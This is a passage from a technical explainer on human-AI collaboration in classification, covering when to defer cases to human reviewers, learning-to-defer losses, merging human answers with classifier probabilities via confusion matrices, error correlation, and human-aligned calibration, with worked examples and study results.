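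A handover does improve accuracy when the crowd's most common answer is usually wrong. Suppose a share $t$ of the photos show cats and the rest show dogs. Model A is right with probability $t$ and the reviewer with probability $0.6t + 0.3(1 - t)$, so the reviewer is better when $t$ is below 3/7 (about 43%). If only 20% of the photos show cats, the reviewer is right 36% of the time and model A 20%. But a classifier trained on the true labels would answer "dog" and be right 80% of the time, so better training would still help more than a handover.

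### When a person can do better

The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows nothing about the truth beyond what the classifier has taken from the photo, which is often false. Suppose a weak network gives 1,000 photos the same probabilities, 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for frog, because it cannot tell them apart. If every photo is blurred enough to split people 60/30/10, a reviewer will get about 460 right and the network 600. But if the photos are sharp and plainly show 600 cats, 300 dogs and 100 frogs, the reviewer will get nearly all of them right. The network's confidence is the same and is calibrated to outcomes in both cases.

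The main argument against using human doubt to trigger handovers is that soft labels lower the network's confidence on photos that people also find hard, and a reviewer from the same crowd can help least with those. By contrast, a person can easily resolve doubt that comes from the network's own limitations, as with the clear digits that small networks misread.

With real classifiers, low confidence usually reflects a mixture of the two. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied a classifier that decides whether pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. It deferred about 1% of them. In the study, 198 people each judged 80 deferred pictures, half of which the classifier had got wrong. When participants could not see the classifier's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly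 and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about chance.

The classifier was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. If people performed as they did in the experiment, they would be right on about 60% of those pictures, so handing them over would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points. On a sample that included easy pictures, individual volunteers had been right 96% of the time. A reviewer's average accuracy can therefore differ greatly from their accuracy on the cases they will receive.

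Other reviewers may have advantages that the labelling crowd lacked. A doctor may have known the patient for years. The people who labelled CIFAR-10H sorted tiny pictures as quickly as they could, while a paid reviewer might have a minute and the full-size original. The crowd's label shares then underestimate the reviewer's accuracy. If 60% of the blurred photos show cats, any reviewer who is right more than 60% of the time is worth asking, regardless of how the crowd split.

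Asking several people can also help, but the gain is limited. If the photo shows a cat, one person from the crowd is right 60% of the time, and a vote among five, with ties broken at random, is right about 75% of the time. A vote among 50 would almost always produce "cat". But model A already gives that answer, so a panel from the same crowd can at best equal a classifier that has learned the crowd's distribution exactly. Panels are more useful when the classifier misjudges the crowd's split, as real classifiers do on many photos, or when the members have different information to share.

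*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) assumes that people who decide with a machine's advice don't notice how much its information overlaps with their own. If the overlap is severe, letting the machine decide alone gives the best results as soon as it is more capable than the person, but if the overlap is moderate, the machine has to be more capable by some margin.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

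Training a classifier to be confident where people are confident could also stop it from handing over cases that a person would get right. Suppose a network trained without zebra photos has to classify a sharp photo of a zebra, and the closest available class is "horse". Nearly everyone would choose "horse" without hesitation. If the network has learned to be confident about sharp photos, it might answer "deer" with a confidence of 0.97. A system that hands over only cases with confidence below 0.8 would then keep this one.

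There is little evidence that soft labels cause this in practice, and Peterson and colleagues' networks did better with soft labels on the test set that included zebras. But a sharp training photo has a target of 1 under both hard and soft labels, so human labels do not teach a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A system that relies on human-like confidence needs a separate check for them.

### Learning to defer

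The comparison rule requires an estimate of the person's chance of being right. The simplest approach is to train a classifier, train a separate model to predict the person's errors, and defer when the person looks more likely to be right than the classifier. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who Should Predict?* that a classifier trained this way cannot adapt to the person. Learning to defer instead trains the classifier together with the rejector, which decides when to hand a case to the person.

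Each training example consists of an input $x$, its true class $y$ and a person's answer $h$. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the classifier's answer, and let the rejector's output $r(x)$ be 1 for a handover and 0 otherwise. The joint loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(1 - r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x) \neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h \neq y]\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. The loss is simply the error rate of whichever party answers. An organisation can add a charge for each handover or limit how many there are.

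Training cannot minimise this loss directly, because a count of errors changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Researchers replace it with a smooth stand-in, called a surrogate. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed one in 2020 that gives the network an extra score for "defer" and puts all $K + 1$ scores through a softmax. If $s_k$ is the resulting share for class $k$ and $s_\perp$ the share for "defer", the loss on one example is

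$$-\ln s_y - \mathbf{1}[h = y]\,\ln s_\perp$$

The first term raises the share of the true class. The second raises the share of "defer", but only if the person answered correctly.

To see why this leads to the comparison rule, let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ and $a$ the person's chance of being right. The average loss is lowest when

$$s_k = \frac{q_k}{1 + a}, \qquad s_\perp = \frac{a}{1 + a}$$

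"Defer" therefore has the largest share exactly when $a$ is greater than every $q_k$. If the truth and the reviewer both follow the 60/30/10 split, $a$ is 0.46 and the shares are about 0.41 for cat, 0.21 for dog, 0.07 for frog and 0.32 for "defer". Cat has the largest share, so the system correctly answers "cat" without asking the reviewer.

These shares give an estimate of the person's chance of being right, $s_\perp / (1 - s_\perp)$, but this is a valid probability only if $s_\perp$ is at most one half, and the softmax does not enforce that limit. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated a person who was right 75% of the time on five of CIFAR-10's classes and 20% of the time on the other five. On 39.4% of the test pictures, the person's estimated chance of being right was above 1. Even after capping these estimates at 1, they found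 a calibration error of 7.58%.

Their alternative replaces the single softmax with separate yes-or-no questions. One question for each class is whether the input belongs to it, and a further question is whether the person will be right. If $g_\perp$ is the score for that last question, the estimated chance is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g_\perp}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. In the same simulation, this one-vs-all version had a calibration error of 3.01%. It was about as accurate as the softmax version or better on tasks that included hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions. A disadvantage is that the class probabilities no longer add up to one, so only the confidence in the top class remains usable.

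Both surrogates are consistent: with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the loss yields the best possible rule. That guarantee may not hold for simple models. Mozannar and colleagues constructed a problem in which the person is perfect in one region and a straight boundary separates the classes everywhere else. A linear classifier and a linear rejector could solve this problem without errors, but none of the earlier methods they tested found a good pair. They also proved that no fast algorithm can reliably find a pair even slightly better than a coin toss, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. They offer an exact method for problems of moderate size and a new surrogate for cases where an error-free pair exists.

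### Using human labels to train the rejector

Data on human confusion could also be used in learning to defer. The classifier could learn from true labels, while the rejector learns from people's answers where people tend to go wrong. If the blurred photos always show cats, the classifier's confidence would approach 1 and the reviewer's estimated chance of being right would be 0.60, so the system would classify the photos itself rather than pass them to the reviewer. It would do the same with photos on which the classifier has learned a cue that people miss.

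Datasets with many labels per item work well for training a model to hand cases to a person. The surrogate losses for this task normally use one person's answer $h$ per example, so the term $\mathbf{1}[h = y]$, which records whether that answer matches the true class $y$, is either 0 or 1. With 50 labels, a team can replace this term with the share of people who chose the true class, such as 0.60 if 30 of them correctly labeled a photo of a cat. The loss is linear in this term, so the average loss stays the same and the training signal becomes less noisy.

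The main obstacle is that this method needs a true label as well as people's answers. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the two differ even when both come from people. In their example, three or more radiologists agree on the true label, and $h$ is the answer of another radiologist. The sentence about the parachute has no such label. If researchers treat the majority vote as the truth, an ideal classifier is always right by definition and never needs to defer. If they treat one randomly drawn vote as the truth, the reviewer's chance of matching it is again $\sum_k p_k^2$. A platform may still want a person to judge a contested comment, but the reason would have to be accountability or fairness, because another member of the crowd would not improve on the ideal classifier's accuracy.

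The labels must also come from people who resemble the eventual reviewers. If a rejector is trained on labels from a hurried crowd but the cases go to a specialist, it will underestimate the specialist's accuracy and keep cases it should hand over. An advantage of soft-label training is that it requires no true labels. A team could use the human labels to train both the classifier and the rejector, provided that it recalibrates the classifier's confidence to outcomes before comparing it with the person's chance of being right. Where true labels exist, though, the human labels seem better used in the rejector, as Raghu and colleagues' results on second opinions also suggest.

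### How much the rejector must know about the person

Even a well-calibrated estimate of the person's chance of being right can lead to the wrong handovers. Suppose the classifier gives each of 200 photos a confidence of 0.60. It is right on 60% of each half, while the reviewer is right on 95% of one half and 45% of the other, but the rejector can't distinguish the halves. It correctly estimates that the reviewer is right 70% of the time on average, so it hands over all 200 photos, and the reviewer gets 140 right. Handing over only the half that suits the reviewer would have produced 155 correct answers, 95 from the reviewer and 60 from the classifier.

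Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $D^*$ be the set of cases on which the person is more likely to be right than the classifier. Suppose the rejector sorts cases into groups, its estimates are calibrated within each group, and exact ties between person and classifier are negligible. The rejector then makes the fewest possible errors if and only if each group lies entirely inside $D^*$ or entirely outside it. In the example, the condition fails because the single group of 200 photos contains cases both inside and outside $D^*$.

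This requirement is harder to meet when the person's expertise is more specialised. If a radiologist is excellent on some rare patterns and ordinary on others, the rejector must learn to recognise those patterns. In the extreme, it would model the radiologist's judgement so well that the radiologist might no longer be needed. Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the rejector the classifier's probabilities, which most existing systems do not do. The rejector then automatically separates cases with different classifier outputs, and only has to learn the person's strengths.

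A corollary covers people who have information that the system lacks. Suppose 200 scans look alike to the system, and the classifier is right on 70% of them. The doctor knows half of the patients and is right about 95% of those, but only 55% of the strangers. The rejector can't separate the two groups, so its best policy is to hand all 200 to the doctor, whose average of 75% gives 150 correct answers. If the rejector had data on which patients were strangers, it could leave those to the classifier and reach 165. More training scans can't close this gap, because the missing information is not in the scans. The gap disappears only if that information never changes whether the doctor or the classifier is the better choice.

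Handing a case to a person is most worthwhile when the person has private information, but that information also makes it hard to choose the right cases to hand over. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that when a person has a lot of private information, it is more natural to merge the person's and the classifier's answers than to hand the case over. Their proofs assume that both person and classifier are calibrated, and they tested the delegation results only in small simulations, if at all.

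### How people respond to a handover

Most of this theory treats the person's skill as fixed. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that this skill can depend on which cases the system hands over. Deferral rules were found to send people disproportionately many cases from rare classes. When three rules each deferred 10% of a set of chest X-rays, they handed over 38% to 48% of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, a condition present in about 3% of the training images.

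They then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some people saw equal numbers of each, and others saw a set in which 90% belonged to one class. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies in the balanced set, but 62% when smooth galaxies made up 90% of the set. Accuracy on galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they were the majority. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced set and about 65% in the unbalanced ones.

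Pesenti and colleagues think that people expected a more even mixture and began to distrust their own judgement after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided sets, the longer the run, the more likely a change of answer was to be wrong. That analysis was exploratory. Nobody had told the participants that the mixture might be uneven, so a warning might help. Human confusion data usually come from annotators labelling a balanced collection. If a classifier then hands reviewers mostly cats and dogs, their accuracy may differ from what the original labels suggest.

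Telling people that a model has handed them a case can also change their accuracy. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, participants were right on 58.4% of the deferred pictures when they saw no message and 61.9% when a message said that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people took the message as a sign that the pictures were difficult and concentrated harder.

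A trial with clinicians had a less encouraging result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and the clinicians chose treatments. They made every decision and the system withheld some of its predictions, so this was not deferral in the strict sense. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes deferral, which allocates authority over a decision, from selective disclosure, which allocates information and always leaves the decision to the person.

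Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system replaced predictions likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the rest. The table covers only decisions where the system withheld its prediction or would have withheld it. A false positive means treating a condition the patient does not have, and a false negative means failing to treat one the patient has.

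| Setting | Treatment accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Harmful predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Harmful predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments that wrong advice had caused, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they had without AI. Accuracy was seven points lower than without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the conditions the system did report may have come to mind more easily.

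The false negative rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore reduce the problem, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small for a formal comparison.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or the mere presence of the tool could partly explain the rise in false negatives. The randomised comparison was between the two groups with AI, whose false negative rates were almost identical. Tiredness alone would probably have raised false positives too, but these stayed at their original level when the system withheld its predictions. The trial also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of those withheld were correct. The trial therefore shows how people react to a nearly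 ideal system, and a classifier with human-like confidence would be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold.

Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. On those, people who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53.3% of the recommendations if the adviser had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it never had. Among the other participants, acceptance was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

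Accepting the advice more often did no harm here because it was always sound, but a real system's advice is sometimes wrong. In cases where the other group got no advice, the adviser recommended one particular good option to the comparison group, whatever the participant had chosen. It therefore sometimes told people who had already picked an equally good option to change their answer for no benefit, which may have put off the self-rated experts. Part of the difference between the groups may come from avoiding these pointless corrections, which a designer could do without making the system abstain on hard cases.

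## Merging a person's answer with the classifier's

Merging uses both the person's answer and the classifier's, rather than only one of them as a handover does. A person has to look at every case, so merging saves no labour, but it also doesn't need a rejector to estimate whether the person or the classifier is better on a given kind of case. The more confident the classifier is, the less the person's answer can change the result, so models A and B behave very differently under merging.

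### The confusion-matrix rule

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, proposed a simple rule. It needs the person's confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true class. Let $c_{k,h}$ be the share of items of class $k$ that the person labels $h$, and $f_k$ the classifier's probability for class $k$. If the person answers $h$, the merged probability of class $k$ is

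$$\frac{c_{k,h}\, f_k}{\sum_j c_{j,h}\, f_j}$$

Suppose someone says that the blurred photo shows a dog. In the past, this person has said "dog" for 20% of cats, 70% of dogs and 10% of frogs. (These figures happen to add up to 100%, but they need not, because each is a share of a different class.)

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix entries for the answer "dog" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Model A's probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
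| Product | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Merged with model A | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Model B's probabilities | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Merged with model B | 0.87 | 0.13 | below 0.01 |

With model A the merged answer is "dog", and with model B it is still "cat". This person says "dog" 3.5 times as often for dogs as for cats, so their answer overturns "cat" only if the classifier gives cat less than 3.5 times the probability of dog. Model A gives cat twice the probability of dog, and model B gives it about 24 times the probability.

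The rule works well on photographs. Kerrigan and colleagues used it to reduce the error rate on CIFAR-10H to 2.9%, compared with 4.6% for a person alone and 6.1% for a network alone. On ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs in 16 classes, the merged error rate was 6.6%, compared with 10.0% for the person and 11.1% for the network. Ten labelled examples were enough to fit the rule, because fitting starts from the assumption that people are about equally accurate on every class and adjusts it. When the researchers used only the network's top answer, without its probabilities, merging no longer helped on CIFAR-10H.

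In another experiment, researchers changed a network's temperature, which altered its confidence but not its answers. When the network was far too confident, the error rate of the merged answers approached the network's own, and when it was far too unsure, the rate approached the person's. Merging with a calibrated network gave a lower error rate than either. By that reasoning, the better partner is whichever of models A and B is calibrated to outcomes.

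### The same evidence counted twice

The rule assumes that, among items of the same true class, the person's answer is unrelated to the classifier's probabilities. Blur breaks this assumption, because the cat photos for which the classifier's predictions are less confident tend to be the ones people get wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues accept that the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, but found the dependence fairly weak in both of their datasets.

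To see what goes wrong when the assumption fails, imagine that cats and dogs are equally common and that the only clue in each photo is the shape of an ear. The ear looks like a dog's in 80% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos. A classifier that sees a dog-like ear gives dog a probability of 0.80, which is exactly right. A person sees the same ear and says "dog". Their matrix entries are 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 for cats, so the merged probability of dog is

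$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

The true chance is still 0.80, since the person has added nothing new. The rule gives 0.94 because it counts the same ear twice. That figure would have been correct if the person had relied on a separate, equally strong clue, such as the tail.

Both parties in this example are already calibrated, so calibration doesn't solve the problem. A formula that receives only their two predictions can't distinguish one clue from two. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that even when both predictors are calibrated, no fixed method of combining their probabilities guarantees that the team will do at least as well as its less accurate member, unless the method essentially always follows the same member. The theorem has a small exception for cases where one of the two is certain.

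On the blurred photo, double counting can reverse a good answer. Assume again that model A's probabilities are the true ones and that the reviewer has no information beyond the pixels. When this reviewer says "dog", the chance of a cat is still 60%, but the merged answer switches to "dog", which is right 30% of the time. If the rest of the confusion matrix is similar, the merged answer always matches the reviewer's, and accuracy on photos like this one falls from 60% to 46%, the same loss as from a handover.

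The matrix describes the person's average reliability over all photos, sharp and blurred, so it overstates their reliability on the blurred ones. A classifier trained to match human uncertainty has low confidence on those same photos, so the person's answer gets the most influence where the matrix overstates their reliability the most. I think this is the main argument against using such a classifier with this rule.

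Fitting a separate matrix to each kind of photo would avoid the problem. If the system knew that 30% of people say "dog" for this photo whatever animal it shows, the three entries would all be 0.3, and merging would leave model A's probabilities unchanged. The merging rule could therefore use human label distributions to estimate how informative a person's answer is on a given photo, while the classifier learned from true labels. Another remedy is to model the overlap directly. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) does this with a rule that includes independent merging as a special case, but the rule needs probabilities from every source, and a person usually gives only a label.

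### What merging does to calibration

Nalisnick and colleagues analysed the confusion-matrix rule and a more flexible method, in which a second model learns to predict the probability of each class from the person's answer and the classifier's output together. They asked whether the merged probabilities stay calibrated within the groups of cases that the person and the classifier can each distinguish.

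The best possible second model stays calibrated within the classifier's groups but generally not within the person's, because a single answer doesn't show how sure the person was. Suppose 200 photos look alike to the classifier, but the person can see that half of them have a 90% chance of showing a dog and the other half have a 50% chance. In Nalisnick and colleagues' model, someone who is 90% sure of "dog" says so 90% of the time, so this person says "dog" for 90 photos in the first half and 50 in the second. Of those 140 photos, 81 + 25 = 106 really show dogs, so the merged probability is 0.76 for all of them, when it should be 0.90 for those in the first half and 0.50 for those in the second. In a simulation of this effect, the merged predictor's calibration error within the person's groups was 0.09 when the person's and the classifier's information overlapped and 0.14 when it did not.

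The confusion-matrix rule has the same weakness and another one. It preserves calibration within the classifier's groups only if the independence assumption holds. If the classifier already gives every class its true probability, and the person's answers are informative in general, merging the two makes the probabilities wrong. The second model can avoid this error by learning to give the person's answers no weight.

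So when the person and the classifier look at the same thing, improving the classifier's calibration may make the merged result worse. In the ear example, lowering the classifier's 0.80 to barely above 0.50 would make the classifier badly underconfident, but the merged probability would be almost exactly right at 0.80.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the prediction by varying a network's temperature and merging each version with one human label per photo. On ImageNet-16H, the best-calibrated version never gave the best merged predictor, whether they measured accuracy, calibration error or cross-entropy. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10H.

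They then used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs with patient data, and simulated the people with other models. One simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body. For this person, the best-calibrated image classifier did give the best merged predictor on all three measures. When the simulated person was a copy of the image classifier, accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated version. The researchers also made the simulated people noisy or biased, and the predicted pattern still held in 55 of 56 comparisons.

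The ImageNet-16H result seems to contradict Kerrigan and colleagues, who found that calibrated networks merged best on the same photographs. But Kerrigan and colleagues tested only extreme examples of poor calibration, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues tried a range of temperatures to find the best one. The best temperature may be close to the one that calibrates the network, but not the same. If so, a team that just calibrates its network would lose little.

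These results favour calibrating the classifier to outcomes when a doctor knows the patient's history and the classifier sees only the scan. Some other setting may be best when a reviewer looks at the same photo as the classifier, but the experiments don't suggest that it is the one that matches the human label distribution.

### How correlation limits the gain

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, collected the ImageNet-16H data to study when merging improves accuracy. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. 145 people made 28,997 classifications of these images and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five neural network designs, retrained on the noisy images to different degrees, classified the same images.

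The statistical model gives each party a hidden score for every class and estimates how strongly the two parties' scores are correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Combining a person's answer with a network's therefore adds more information than combining answers from two people or two networks.

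If the two parties are equally able, the formula for how well the pair separates the right class from the wrong ones reduces to

$$r_{\text{pair}} = r_{\text{single}} \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + \rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. The table applies it to a task with two classes on which each party alone is right 75% of the time.

| Correlation | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0% |
| 0.4 | 79.0% |
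| 0.7 | 76.8% |
| 1 | 75.0% |

If the correlation between a person and a network rose to the level between two people, the gain would thus fall from 4.0 points to 1.8. More correlation isn't always harmful, though. If one party is much weaker, the formula can use that party's scores to cancel errors that both share. A rule that assumes independence could not do this.

Steyvers and colleagues counted a person and a network as complementary only if together they beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. In 320 comparisons, mixed pairs usually met this standard only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. A lower correlation between the two would allow a larger gap in accuracy. They conclude that good AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, and note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate people.

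Asking people how sure they were also improved the merged answers. At the highest noise level, merging was 74.8% accurate with all the available information, 73.8% without people's confidence ratings and 70.1% without the networks' probabilities. The ratings recover some of the uncertainty that a label alone leaves out, and they take very little effort to collect.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that some rule based on answers and confidence can beat both the person and the classifier if and only if the correlation between their errors is below a critical value. This correlation measures how much more often the two are wrong on the same items than chance would predict. The critical value falls as the number of classes rises, to about 0.25 for 10 classes and 0.19 for 16. Among 4,000 person-network pairs from the ImageNet-16H data, the 2,153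 below the critical value gained 4.2% on average, while the other 1,847 gained 0.3%, which could be chance.

The data are good evidence that pairs with less overlap in their errors gain more, but the exact threshold is much less secure. The formula is meant for parties that do little better than guessing. If both are right 80% of the time, it gives a critical correlation of 3.2, which is impossible because correlations can't exceed 1. The impossibility result also depends on a particular model of how confidence relates to correctness. For example, if two parties are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of items, so a team could reach 88% if the party that was right was always the more confident one when they disagreed. These thresholds aren't directly comparable with Steyvers and colleagues' 0.4, which is a correlation between hidden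 scores, not errors.

### What training on human confusion should do to the correlation

Soft-label training should raise the correlation between a person's confidence and the classifier's, since that is close to its aim. Pavlovic and colleagues found that networks trained on human soft labels reflected human uncertainty throughout training, unlike networks trained on synthetic labels. If a classifier behaved exactly like another member of the crowd, its confidence would presumably have a correlation of about 0.7 with a person's, as two people's do. By the formula above, merging would then produce less than half as much gain, unless the training also made the classifier more accurate.

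The effect on errors could be much smaller. Models A and B differ in confidence on the blurred photo, but both answer "cat", so they are either both right or both wrong, and their errors overlap equally with a person's. Training that changes few top answers will change the error correlation very little, even if it makes the classifier's uncertainty much more like a person's.

Nobody seems to have measured either correlation before and after soft-label training and then merged the results with a person's answers. In the nearest study, *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained 13 classifiers on CIFAR-N, which has hard labels from three people for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They then measured how often two parties were right or wrong on the same pictures. Two unrelated parties would score 0.5. A classifier and a person scored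 0.46 to 0.49, while two classifiers mostly scored 0.6 or more, even if they had learned from different people's labels. Replacing a classifier's least confident answers with a person's raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points. Using the best available second classifier instead raised it by only 1.1 to 2.4 points, even though the people were less accurate than every classifier.

A classifier can evidently learn from people's labels without making similar mistakes. But Liu and colleagues used training methods designed to limit the effect of wrong labels, which is nearly the opposite of learning human confusion. The people were also wrong on about 18% of the pictures, compared with under 5% in Kerrigan and colleagues' CIFAR-10H tests. Many of those errors were probably careless clicks, which a classifier cannot share.

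Current language models still make different errors from people, so combining their answers can improve accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people were right on 62.5% of a set of AI safety evaluation items and a model on 65.3%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. Choosing the right answer whenever either party had it would give 78% to 79% accuracy for people with a model and 75% for the two models. If training increases the overlap between human and model errors, the increase may be hard to undo. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried to make language models' errors run opposite to people's by prompting alone, and succeeded in only one of 12 attempts. Other methods train a classifier to reduce the overlap.

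### Corrections from people who are unsure

A person can also contribute before the classifier reaches its answer. Concept-based models first estimate features that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predict the species from them. Someone who notices a mistaken feature can correct it, and the model recalculates its answer. Most earlier research assumed that these corrections were always right and certain. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let people enter a probability instead, such as 70% for a blue wing.

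The first experiments used simulated doubt, on chest X-rays and on images of digits that the model had to add up. Models trained only on feature labels marked as certain coped badly with uncertain corrections. Training them on uncertain feature labels restored much of the benefit of corrections, even when the amount of doubt in training differed from the amount in use. Too much doubt in training, however, made the models worse. Because the training did not change the final labels, the models learned to use a person's doubt about features, but not to share people's doubt about the answer.

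To study real human uncertainty, the researchers used photographs of 200 bird species. The original annotators had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the models' accuracy sometimes depended heavily on which number the researchers assigned to "probably". The researchers then asked 89 people for probabilities and collected 4,984 annotations covering 28 groups of features. These people tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100.

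Some of these corrections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and others did the reverse. Training on uncertain labels reduced the damage but did not remove it. The University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?*, a summary of the research, reports that human participants lowered the overall performance of these systems. Part of that drop reflects the comparison with ideal corrections, and the models had already got about half of the bird photographs wrong. The design also penalizes hesitation, because a correction overwrites the model's estimate. If the model correctly gives "blue wing" a probability of 0.95 and an unsure person enters 0.60, the system uses 0.60, whereas a merging rule would have kept some of the model's confidence.

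## Showing the machine's confidence to the person who decides

When a person decides after seeing the machine's output, the person, rather than a formula, judges how much weight to give each side in each case, usually from a single confidence number. Developers commonly try to calibrate that number to outcomes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this isn't enough, because a calibrated number can prevent even a sensible person from making the best decisions.

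### Why calibration may not be enough

Their argument is about yes-or-no outcomes and decisions, such as whether a growth is malignant and whether to operate. Confidence here means the probability that the growth is malignant, even when it is below one half.

1. Operating on a malignant growth and leaving a benign one alone are better than the two possible mistakes.
2. The doctor forms an opinion before seeing the machine's number, and may know things that the machine doesn't, such as the patient's history.
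3. A rational doctor who would operate when both confidences are 70% would also operate when both are 80%.
4. Calibration holds on average over all scans that get the same number from the machine. It need not hold among only the scans that worry the doctor.
5. Among scans with the same number, the more worrying ones may therefore be malignant less often. The best policy would then be to operate only on the less worrying ones, which a rational doctor would never do.

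The second premise matters because, if the doctor's opinion added nothing to the machine's number, a simple cut-off on a calibrated number would give the best decisions.

In an invented example, old scars look alarming to both the doctor and the machine, but only the machine detects a fine texture typical of cancer. The table shows how many of 300 scans are malignant.

| | Machine's confidence 15% | Machine's confidence 60% |
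|---|---|---|
| Doctor less worried | 15 of 150 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Doctor more worried | 15 of 50 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 200 scans in the first column are malignant and 60 of the 100 in the second. The doctor's worry is also informative on average: 35% of the more worrying scans are malignant, compared with 27.5% of the others. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to operate only on the group in which 80% of scans are malignant, which gives 240 right decisions. But a rational doctor who operates on those patients must also operate on patients with more worrying scans and the same machine confidence. That gives 230 right decisions, the most any rational policy can achieve.

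Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such situations exist, even when the machine's confidence equals the true probability given its inputs. The proof doesn't show how common they are.

### Human-aligned confidence

The trouble in the table comes from one comparison, in which the chance of cancer falls from 80% to 40% as the doctor's worry rises. Human-aligned confidence rules out such reversals. Let $h$ be the person's confidence in an outcome and $b$ the machine's. The machine's confidence is perfectly aligned if, whenever $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$,

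$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid h, b) \le \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h', b')$$

The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule:

$$\text{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\; b \le b'} \bigl[\Pr(Y = 1 \mid h, b) - \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h', b')\bigr]$$

In the table, the alignment error is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If alignment is perfect, some rational policy is always the best possible one. Otherwise, the best rational policy may do worse than the best possible policy, but the loss cannot exceed a limit proportional to the alignment error. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the limit is 2.5 times the error. For the table, the limit is 1 per decision, which is the largest loss possible, so it guarantees nothing. The actual loss is 10 decisions in 300, or about 0.03 per decision. The theorem is therefore informative only when the alignment error is small.

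Alignment may also make the machine easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best policy is to set a cut-off on the machine's confidence for each level of the person's confidence. A doctor with three levels of confidence, using a machine with 100 possible confidence values, would have to learn three cut-offs instead of the right decision for each of 300 combinations. In tests on data from real participants, a learning algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even when alignment was imperfect. People may learn differently from these algorithms, though.

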